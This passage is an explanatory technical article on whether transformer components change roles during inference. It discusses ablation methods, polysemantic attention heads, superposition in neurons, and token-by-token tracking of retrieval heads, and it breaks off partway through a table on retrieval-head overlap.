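# Do transformer components change roles during inference? Distributed function and functional plasticity in language models

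## What stays fixed during generation and what a change of role could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Almost all are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention heads and feed-forward layers alternately add to a shared set of vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain such networks from their internal computations, want to know what each part contributes to an answer. Their findings make it hard to assign each part a single, fixed job. Several heads may share one task, one head may matter to tasks that seem unrelated, and deleting a head often harms the model less than the head's contribution would suggest. Such findings led to the idea that a transformer's parts change jobs during inference, that is, while the trained model is running. This idea, sometimes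 called "repurposing", has no canonical statement, and the word covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

### How a transformer produces a token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table supplies a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a single attention head, a whole attention layer, a feed-forward layer or one neuron.

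An attention head moves information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j* and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one. The head gets those weights by computing a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including it, and then scoring how well query and key match. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions with high scores. Elhage and colleagues make a good deal of the fact that these two operations are separable: where a head reads from is one matter, what it carries away is another. All heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up.

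A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds back a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. Before each of these blocks, the model normalises the stream by rescaling its vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and others use, only divides by the root mean square.

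After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that a head's output at the newest position depends on that position's query and on the keys and values of every position so far (a value is the part of a position's information that the head can copy). The software can therefore store old keys and values instead of recomputing them. At each step, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of methods for managing this store, the new query attends to everything in it and the model adds one new entry per layer. Positions that the model has already processed stay the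 same because nothing later in the text can influence them. Someone who claims that a head did one job at the tenth generated token and another at the two-hundredth is therefore comparing the same head at two positions, with a different residual stream at each and more stored keys and values at the second.

### What fixed weights rule out

Training sets the matrices, and ordinary generation does not change them. Each component is therefore a function in the mathematical sense, so a feed-forward layer always returns the same output for the same stream vector. A head also returns the same output if the stream vectors at all the positions it can attend to are the same.

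The input varies during generation. The context grows by one token at each step, and the earlier layers write different things into the residual stream as a result. In mixture-of-experts models, the path through the network varies too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions these models as networks with sparsely activating parts. For each token, a small router selects which of many feed-forward "experts" will run. But training has fixed the weights of the router and every expert, so routing changes only which of these fixed rules the model applies.

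An ordinary model's weights stay fixed during generation, so a "repurposed" component cannot have received a new rule. A head's causal role is what its output contributes to the answer on a given input, directly and through later components. If that role differs between two tokens, either the head received different input or its output was added to a stream where later components used it differently. This argument does not apply to models that update their weights while running.

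Heads differ in how much a varying input affects them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much they differ from a stand-in whose attention depends only on which tokens are present and which tend to occur together. Heads that always attend one position back rank near the bottom, because the particular context hardly affects them. Three induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next, are among the top twenty. It would be odd to say that an induction head changes roles whenever it copies a different word, since its rule, even when stated in plain English, stays the same while its output varies enormously.

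Looped language models can help test whether a changed input changes a head's role, because they run one block of layers several times for each token, so the same heads receive a changed stream on every pass. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight such models from four families, with between 6 and 20 passes per token. They found that the heads kept their roles from pass to pass, apart from a small shared drift. This suggests that a head's role need not change when its input does. However, the models were small, and repeated passes over one token differ from moving on to a new one.

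In *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) object to describing inference as the application of transformations fixed by training. They agree that the matrices that produce keys and values are fixed, but argue that the keys and values form further matrices, which a head applies to the current query much as a network applies its weights. On this view, the model builds new transformations from each prompt. They illustrate this with a Turing test in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 72.8% of 254 conversations when it had a 187-word prompt describing a persona, and in 35.5% of 141 when it had only a 21-word instruction. They do not present this result as a test of their view, and it could not be one, because someone who thinks inference applies a fixed rule to varying input would also expect prompts to matter.

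The disagreement is about what counts as the input. If the stored keys and values are treated as parameters, the map from query to output is a new function at every step, but if the whole context is treated as input, the function stays the same throughout. Giunti and Garavaglia say they are redescribing the standard mathematics, not replacing it, so no experiment will decide between the two descriptions. Theories on which context acts like a change of weights also leave the stored weights unchanged. The wording does affect how impressive "repurposing" sounds. If building new keys and values counts as repurposing, then every head in every transformer is repurposed at every token, and the hypothesis is trivially true.

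### Four claims that can be tested

Although generation does not rewrite the rule a component follows, the idea that components change roles can still be tested. It divides into four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

*Spread* is the claim that many components together carry one function. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris", and nine heads in six different layers each supply about a ninth of the push towards that word. The function is spread across the heads, but they may contribute in exactly the same way every time the prompt runs, so the example shows no change of role. Evidence against spread would be a small set of components that produces the behaviour on fresh prompts without help from the others. Failing to find one indispensable head does not establish spread, because later parts of the network may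 compensate for the loss of an important head and so mask its importance.

In *multiple use*, by contrast, one component has several functions, depending on the input. A head might carry a character's name forward in a story and help to close an open bracket in a Python file. One could refute this by showing that the head makes no difference in one of the two settings, or by finding a single description that covers both. If the head copies whatever followed the last similar passage, for example, it has one job that is useful in both stories and code. How finely one describes a job therefore settles part of the question before any experiment, and a defender of multiple use ought to show that the single description is too vague to predict what the head does. A head may also be the wrong unit. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons and layers.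 If so, some multiple use will result from where researchers have drawn the boundaries between components.

*Shift during generation* is the claim that the set of components serving a function changes from one generated token to the next. It is the claim closest to what most people would understand by repurposing. Suppose a model solving a word problem about 37 sheep copies "37" from the question at the twelfth token of its answer and again at the ninetieth. It would be a shift if one pair of heads did the copying the first time and another pair the second. If the same pair did it both times, that would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if the active heads differed only when the task differed, for instance because one token is a number from the question and the next is a comma, since a network with specialised parts would be expected to use different heads for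 different tasks. A test therefore has to keep the function the same while the token changes, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

*Takeover* means that one component starts performing another's function after the other is damaged. For example, an experimenter removes the head that supplies a name, and a second head, which had been contributing almost nothing, starts attending to the name and writing it into the residual stream. It isn't takeover if the second head was already writing the name at full strength before the removal, or if the output recovered because a component that had been opposing the first head's signal became inactive once that signal was gone. Evidence for takeover must show that the second head's own contribution changed towards the missing function. Even from a clear case, we could infer little about ordinary text generation, because no heads are removed there.

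A function can therefore be spread across several parts, and one part can have several uses, even in a model whose parts never change roles on a given kind of input. Only the other two meanings describe a change, and takeover happens only in response to an intervention.

### Ablation

Most of the evidence on all four comes from ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output while the model runs and observe how the answer changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives exact definitions of the usual forms. If $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the average of $A$ over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with $A(x')$, the component's output on another input $x'$ drawn from that set.

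A head's output on a given input is its average output plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that writes nearly the same vector whatever the text will therefore look important under zero ablation and idle under mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, since there is no reason to expect a component's resting state to be zero. Resampling uses outputs that the component really produces, but it adds noise.

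Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert false information, which they call "spoofing". Spoofing makes the later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or gives them a combination of signals that never came up in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component was for. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They compare it with older methods on a standard test for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The best constant carries no more information about the input than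 the other replacements do, so the difference must be spoofing. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations came from the replacement itself.

### Direct effect and total effect

Because every component adds to the stream, one can break the logits down into contributions. If $o_c$ is what component *c* writes at the final position and $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, then

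$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0 + \sum_c o_c\Big)\, G\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $G$ a fixed scaling from the last normalisation and $\sigma$ the size by which that normalisation divides. The catch is that $\sigma$ itself depends on the whole sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by holding $\sigma$ at the value it had in the undisturbed run, after which each contribution is strictly additive.

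They also define the two effects that matter most in this literature. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components can change in response. Only a component's output at the final position can have a direct effect on the answer there, because output from earlier positions must first pass through an attention head.

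An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A model reads "The capital of France is", and the quantity of interest is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Head B and the feed-forward layer come after head A, and $\sigma$ stays fixed.

| Contribution to "Paris" minus "Rome" | Intact model | Head A zeroed, others held | Head A zeroed, others free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
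| Head A | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Feed-forward layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The direct effect of removing head A is 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0. The total effect is only 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5, because the later components made up half the loss. This is called self-repair. If head B had depended on head A's output, its contribution would have fallen too, and the total effect would have been larger in magnitude than the direct effect.

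Now suppose the experimenter resamples by replacing head A's output with its output on "The capital of Italy is". Head A then contributes −3.0, and its direct effect doubles to −6.0. With the others held fixed, the model answers "Rome". The head itself is unchanged; the effect is larger because the experimenter has inserted a wrong answer instead of only withholding the right one.

### Function relative to inputs and measures

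Any claim about what a component does depends on a set of inputs and a way of measuring. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a functional role should ideally cover both what makes the component active and what follows when it is, and that any such description remains a hypothesis until tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that researchers often infer the role of an internal part by intervening on it and watching behaviour, so "inner mechanism" and "outward behaviour" are less distinct than the field's description of itself suggests. A researcher who watches a different behaviour may well infer a different role for the same component.

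A change in a neuron's apparent function between two datasets is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron in two ways. The clearest example comes from BERT, an older transformer that reads whole sentences and does not generate text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels showed characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. However, they also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions in the layer's activation space, which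 correspond to no neuron, compared with 80% of neurons and 14% of random sets of sentences. Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space and neighbouring sentences tend to resemble one another, so almost any direction will pick out sentences that seem to share a theme.

A head's apparent role also depends on which effect is measured. An appendix to *Successor Heads* (2023) calculates how much of one head's usefulness comes from "successorship", the step from one item in an ordered series to the next, and how much comes from other behaviours, such as completing acronyms. Successorship accounted for 33% by direct effect with resampling, 27% by total effect with mean ablation, and 6.5% by indirect effect, which counts only the influence that passes through later components. By indirect effect, the head contributed more to "greater-than" comparisons (12%)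 than to successorship.

Even the choice of metric can make a component look vital or trivial. In the invented example, zeroing head A and letting the others respond reduces the logit difference by 30%. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only two candidates, the probability of "Paris" falls from 99.3% to 97.1%, and accuracy does not change. Someone who scored head A by logits on one prompt and by accuracy on the next could report that it had lost its role, even though it had done the same thing both times.

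## Surveys of single heads and neurons that do several jobs

Researchers call a head or neuron "polysemantic" if it does several unrelated things and "monosemantic" if it does only one. If the claim of multiple use is right, models should contain polysemantic components. Most of the evidence for them comes from surveys, in which researchers observe a component over a large sample of text and sort its behaviour into jobs. The number of jobs they find depends a good deal on how they sort the behaviour. A survey also provides little evidence about whether the model needs the component for each job, unless researchers go on to intervene on the component.

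### Splitting a head's output into features

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild vectors from inside a model as sums of fixed directions, or "features". The autoencoder has many features but can use only a few for any one vector. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something a person can name, such as "the current sentence is a question".

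GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads. For each layer, Kissane and colleagues joined the outputs of the twelve heads end to end into one vector $z$ and trained an autoencoder to write it as

$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i$ is its strength on the present input (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. On average only 3 to 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer. With the rebuilt vector in place of the real one, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the predictive accuracy that it would lose if the layer's attention output were zero.

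Each direction $d_i$ also consists of twelve shorter vectors laid end to end, one per head. The length of head *k*'s part, relative to the others, serves as a measure of how far the feature belongs to that head:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest scores for each of the 144 heads and read the texts that activated them. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, had features that seemed unrelated to one another.

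This procedure may undercount a head's jobs, because a head with ten related features may have another job further down its list. It may also overcount them, because a reader may miss what ten different-looking features have in common. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Assigning features to heads is itself difficult. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from the AI company Anthropic, that different heads contribute to such features on different prompts. A score computed from the autoencoder's weights cannot capture this variation between prompts.

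Kissane and colleagues therefore checked one head, 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero), without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it both copied digits, such as the repeated 8 in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicted base64, the random-looking letters and digits that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address. The researchers built an artificial dataset for each job, ablated every head in layer 10 in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both datasets.

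That is much better evidence of multiple use than a list of feature labels, because the head made a difference in both settings. A single description of the head would have to be something like "favours short strings of letters and digits", which doesn't predict which digit it will copy. But this is only one of 130 heads, and it was compared only with the heads in its own layer. For the other heads, the 90% figure depends on one person's reading of features.

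### Unrelated behaviours in one head

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B, whose measured usefulness depended heavily on which effect was measured, is a second case with causal evidence. *Successor Heads* examined what the head does on ordinary text, using 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At every position, the researchers replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average value and looked for tokens that became harder to predict. Some were successors, such as "15" after "low-dose administration of 14- and". Others were acronyms, such as "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". Successors accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit, and 28.7% fitted none of the researchers' four categories.

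The two jobs are distinct, but the head doesn't have separate modes for lists and technical prose. Both behaviours may come into play at the same token, because, as *Successor Heads* points out, a phrase like "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by either "Second" or "FLC". Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim had described another polysemantic head in 2023, in a model with only four layers.

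More recent work has found the same thing in a commercial model. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an interactive tool of that name to inspect heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified one early-layer head, which attends from a newline to the previous one, as part of the mechanism that tracks line length. On a broad sample of text, the same head also joins the two parts of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776, and the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret".

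To test whether these behaviours were distinct, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. All three sets separated into clusters that matched the three behaviours. They treat this as a way of generating hypotheses, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect where the head attends. Even a correct description of a behaviour may be incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that the examples did not reveal. They did not ablate the head on each kind of text, so the result establishes three patterns of attention but not how much the model relies on each.

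One can also look for several jobs in the weights. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the matrix that scores queries against keys into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each part raises the attention score when the current position lines up with $q_i$ and the earlier position lines up with $k_i$. An automatic labeller then described the texts on which each direction was most active. In one Llama 3.2-1B head, one pair of directions concerned holidays and festivals, and another concerned places. When Cho and colleagues set $\lambda$ for the holiday pair to zero, the head lost much of its tendency to link "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

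The holiday result comes from an intervention, though on the head's attention and not on the model's answer. The number of labels is weaker evidence, because this decomposition produces many pairs of directions for any ordinary head, whether it has one job or several. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, and that a single direction need not correspond to a single meaning.

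### One rule that looks like several

A survey could easily overcount polysemantic heads, as another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. Luger and colleagues found that the texts on which the head was most active included sentiment classifications and two-speaker dialogues, but no multiple-choice questions. The features involved in one kind of text did not appear in the others, so the head would probably have counted as polysemantic by the standard of unrelated features.

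The head used those features in much the same way each time. When the model was about to produce matching content, the head attended to content that earlier layers had marked as relevant and copied it. To look for a common rule in the weights, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up nearby. These features marked something as relevant in other ways, and they had pointed in almost unrelated directions before the key matrix brought them together. When the researchers did the same with the year feature of the line-width head, its neighbours were all about years.

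Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. Their doubt is justified, because the rule "attend to whatever is relevant" comes close to describing attention in general and is too vague to test against new examples. They had also examined only a handful.

A rule is more persuasive when it makes definite predictions. A third head in the same model seemed to connect places and people haphazardly. Luger and colleagues suspected that it picks out the item that doesn't belong, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

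One example still looked like a different behaviour, because the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features into the residual stream at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The head had applied the same rule to the Zambian features, which aren't visible in the text. Luger and colleagues don't claim that this rule covers everything the head does, since some of its examples have no odd one out.

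A head's rule can also include a condition, and the head can appear to lose its job when that condition isn't met. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which had seemed redundant. Kissane and colleagues generated sequences with repeats of different lengths and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would predict. When only one token had recurred, head 5.5 scored 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. Head 5.1 rose above 0.7 once two or more tokens had recurred. The researchers then took real text with long repeats and changed a single token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

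Head 5.1 is better described as an induction head that needs a longer match, though someone who compared the two versions without knowing about this condition might conclude that it had stopped being an induction head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports a result that fits this description. When the researchers gave GPT-2 a passage twice in a row, head 5.1's behaviour changed more than any other head's at the start of the second copy.

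### Heads that fall silent, and heads that respond to context

Some heads that appear to change jobs are only switching between active and dormant. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo et al., 2024) describes heads that are active in one domain of text and dormant in another. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful, the head puts most of the weight on a "sink", usually the first token, whose value adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

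Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that attention sinks received 60% of the attention from all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. He counted a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its attention went to sinks. The median head abstained at 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of the heads abstained at 22.6% or more. In the two layers he tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens damaged the model more than deleting the head. Attention to the sink therefore seems to suppress the head's output rather than retrieve information from the sink.

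A head that is active on code and dormant on novels has one function, which it performs only on some inputs. It would have multiple functions only if it did something else on novels. A survey that uses only novels will also miss whatever such a head does on code.

The stand-in that *Attention Mean Fields* uses to rank heads also provides a measure of how much a head depends on its context, without naming any jobs. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the head's output and the stand-in's, so 0 means that they point in the same direction. Averaged over all heads in GPT-2, this measure was 0.29 on ordinary web text, 0.37 on prompts with five worked examples of a task, and 0.46 on random sequences that partly repeated themselves.

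The difference has two sources, which add up exactly:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\,\bar v_t + \sum_t \hat A_t\,(\bar v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the head's attention to token *t* in this context, and $\hat A_t$ is the attention predicted from its average behaviour. The vector $\bar v_t$ is what the head reads from that token in this context, and $\mu_t$ is what it reads from the token on average. The first sum is large when the head attends to unusual places. The second is large when it attends to its usual places but earlier layers have put unusual content there. On the repeating sequences, unusual attention contributed 0.37 of the 0.46. On the worked examples, unusual content contributed about a third.

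So a head can start writing something new without changing where it attends. Someone who saw only its output might think the head had taken on a new job when the change came from earlier layers. The measure also does not count jobs. Random tokens with no repetition also gave 0.29 in GPT-2, although they contained nothing to work out.

### The Mistral-7B census

Oskin's measurements come from a census that at first looks like the strongest evidence for polysemantic heads. He ran 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels through Mistral-7B and sorted each head's attention into twelve operations by the attended token's position. The operations included reading the previous token, reading a token 17 to 64 places back, and finding the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one. After he excluded attention sinks, the median head's most frequent operation accounted for only 23%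 of its attention. He classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

Much of this results from the choice of categories. Five of the twelve operations are bands of distance within the last 64 tokens, so a head that always averages over recent tokens would score as doing five things. When Oskin merged the operations into four families and counted the same heads again, 191 counted as nearly pure local readers, 159 mixed two families, and 674 mixed local reading with reading from far back.

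Pooling over positions also makes two kinds of head look alike. A head could read the previous token at a quarter of positions and do quite different things elsewhere, or it could spread its attention thinly in the same way at every position. Both would have a previous-token share of about 25%, but only the first might be doing several jobs. Pooled shares therefore can't establish Oskin's conclusion that every head runs several operations at once.

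A head's attention is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Oskin chose sixteen heads for each of five of the twelve operations, and sixteen for attention to distant function words, which is not one of the twelve. He used each group's attention to build a simple forecasting rule, which finds the current token in the stretch of text the heads attended to and copies whatever followed it there. He then measured how often adding this rule to a forecaster based on word counts improved its agreement with the model's top prediction. He did this twice, choosing the heads on one half of the novels and testing them on the other.

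| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention | Gain in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% | at most 0.08 |
| The previous token | 8.1% | at most 0.08 |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% | at most 0.08 |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% | 0.29 and 0.27 |
| Commas, articles and the like, 65 or more back | 17.3% | 0.14 and 0.06 |
| Content words, 65 or more back | 18.4% | 1.56 and 1.60 |

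Distant function words and distant content words receive similar amounts of attention, but the content words contribute at least ten times as much to the prediction. The heads that attend to nearby tokens have low figures, but they may supply information that later layers need before they can predict anything. The sixteen heads in the last row have high figures and resemble the retrieval heads known from other work, but Oskin ablated no heads in the census, so the figures don't show that the model depends on them.

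His data do support one of the more specific findings about GPT-2. In Mistral-7B, 107 heads attended at least three times as strongly as usual to a token that followed a one-token match. In 101 of them, this preference grew at least 1.5-fold as the match lengthened. On this evidence, such heads are normally sensitive to the length of a repeat, and a head that responds weakly to one repeat and strongly to another is not doing two jobs.

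### Neurons and superposition

A feed-forward neuron looks simpler than a head. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the layer as a store of paired vectors. Leaving out constants, its output is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the stream at the current position. The key $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron *i* responds to, the function $\phi$ turns the match into a strength, and the value $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds. (These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike the ones that heads compute from the text.)

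Although each neuron has only one key and one value, many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose, in an invented case, that French text activates neuron A, a date activates neuron B, and a mention of rain activates both. If an active neuron has the value 1 and negative results count as zero, later components can recover all three:

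$$\text{French} = A - B, \qquad \text{date} = B - A, \qquad \text{rain} = A + B - 1$$

Two neurons now carry three features, which causes occasional mistakes. A French sentence with a date in it activates both neurons, so the later components detect rain instead of French and a date. This encoding can still work if the features rarely occur together.

Neuron A writes the same vector for French as for rain. The two cases differ in whether neuron B is also active and in what later components do with the sum. If a causal role is a contribution to the answer, then A literally has two roles, even though neither its pattern nor its output ever changes.

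Like heads, neurons can respond to different-looking inputs for a single reason. *Successor Heads* describes ablating individual neurons in the first feed-forward layer of Pythia-1.4B to find those that matter most for counting upwards. Activity in the sixteen most important neurons often rose and fell with a period of ten, so a neuron might respond to 6, 16 and 26. The feature for numbers ending in 6 seemed to be spread across at least two neurons. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from the layer's representation of numerals. When they applied it to 102 other items, including months, ordinals and letters, it gave the correct last digit of the item's position for 94 of them.

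The inputs "32", "second" and "February" each have a position in their series that ends in 2, although a list containing them could easily be mistaken for three topics. The researchers could change answers that were numbers or months by adding or subtracting these features, but they could not do the same for days or letters.

A neuron writes in only one direction, so a later component can tell its meanings apart only by also using the output of other neurons. A head writes in many directions, and Luger and colleagues point out that it can therefore keep unrelated behaviours separate on its own and be polysemantic without superposition. They don't know whether their line-width head does this.

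Researchers do not yet know whether heads also share features, as neurons do. Jermyn and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attention layer with features that could each draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found that one autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. They took this as significant evidence that features extend across heads and layers, which would be a case of spread. However, a description that uses fewer active features may not match how the model computes. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still suspected that some features are spread across heads but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

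## Tracking heads token by token during generation

A survey pools a head's behaviour over thousands of positions, so it cannot show whether different heads take over a function as the model writes. To detect such changes, researchers have to choose one function and record which heads perform it at each generated token. Retrieval, in which the model copies something from the context into its answer, suits this because a head's attention weights show whether it attended to the copied token.

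### Retrieval heads as a fixed set

The usual way to find retrieval heads comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues' *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025). They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long, unrelated text, the "haystack", and asked a question that only the needle could answer. As the model wrote its answer, they credited a head with a token if the position it attended to most was in the needle and held the token the model was producing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it was credited with, averaged over about 600 tests.

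In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Another 25% to 52% copied occasionally, and the rest never did. A version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts found the needle with 63.6% accuracy when the researchers masked (switched off) its 20 highest-scoring heads, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 heads at random.

These averages pick out a fixed set of heads, but Wu and colleagues found that not all of them were active all the time. Fewer than 1% of heads scored above 0.5, so even most retrieval heads missed most tokens. Some heads were active throughout the sandwich sentence, while others responded only to "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores park". Twelve heads in the Llama model and 36 in Yi-6B-200K copied at least one token in every context tried. The weaker heads were active only for certain tokens and contexts.

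### Scoring every head at every token

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, argue that a fixed set gives the wrong picture of what happens at any particular token. They call the heads with the highest average scores "static" retrieval heads, and the heads that are retrieving at a given step "dynamic" ones. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, which no model could have memorised. At each step *t*, they gave head *h* a score of one or zero:

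$$S_t(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i^* \text{ lies in the needle and } x_{i^*} = \hat y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $i^*$ is the position the head attends to most, $x_{i^*}$ is the token at that position, and $\hat y_t$ is the token the model outputs.

Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.97 were active at an average step, with a standard deviation of 7.69, and 238 were active at least once. To compare sets of heads, Lin and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members two sets have in common divided by the number that belong to either:

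$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The active heads had an average overlap of 0.35 with the top 20 static heads, and of 0.28 with the active heads at the neighbouring step. In the four other models, average overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 with the static heads and from 0.32 to 0.51 between neighbouring steps.

To check whether 20 static heads were too few, Lin and colleagues tried larger static sets. The overlap for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.2106 with the top 50 heads and 0.1236 with the top 100. They concluded that the active heads are not "merely a rotation within a slightly larger fixed pool".

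### The ceiling on the overlap

The overlap would have fallen even if every active head came from a fixed pool, because the Jaccard measure counts each inactive member of the pool as a mismatch. If 13 heads are active and all of them belong to the top 100, the two sets share 13 heads out of 100 in total, so the overlap is 0.13, the maximum possible with 13 active heads. With the actual average of 12.97 active heads, the maximum is 0.1297, and the paper reports an overlap of 0.1236.

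The ratio of these two numbers is informative. At least 100 heads always belong to one set or the other, so an average overlap of 0.1236 requires an average of at least 12.36 active heads inside the top 100. That is 95% of the active heads. The same calculation works for all five models:

| Model | Active heads per step | Highest possible overlap with top 100 | Reported overlap | Share of active heads inside the top 100 |
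|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.1297 | 0.1236 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.0969 | 0.0964 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.2018 | 0.1799 | at least 89% |
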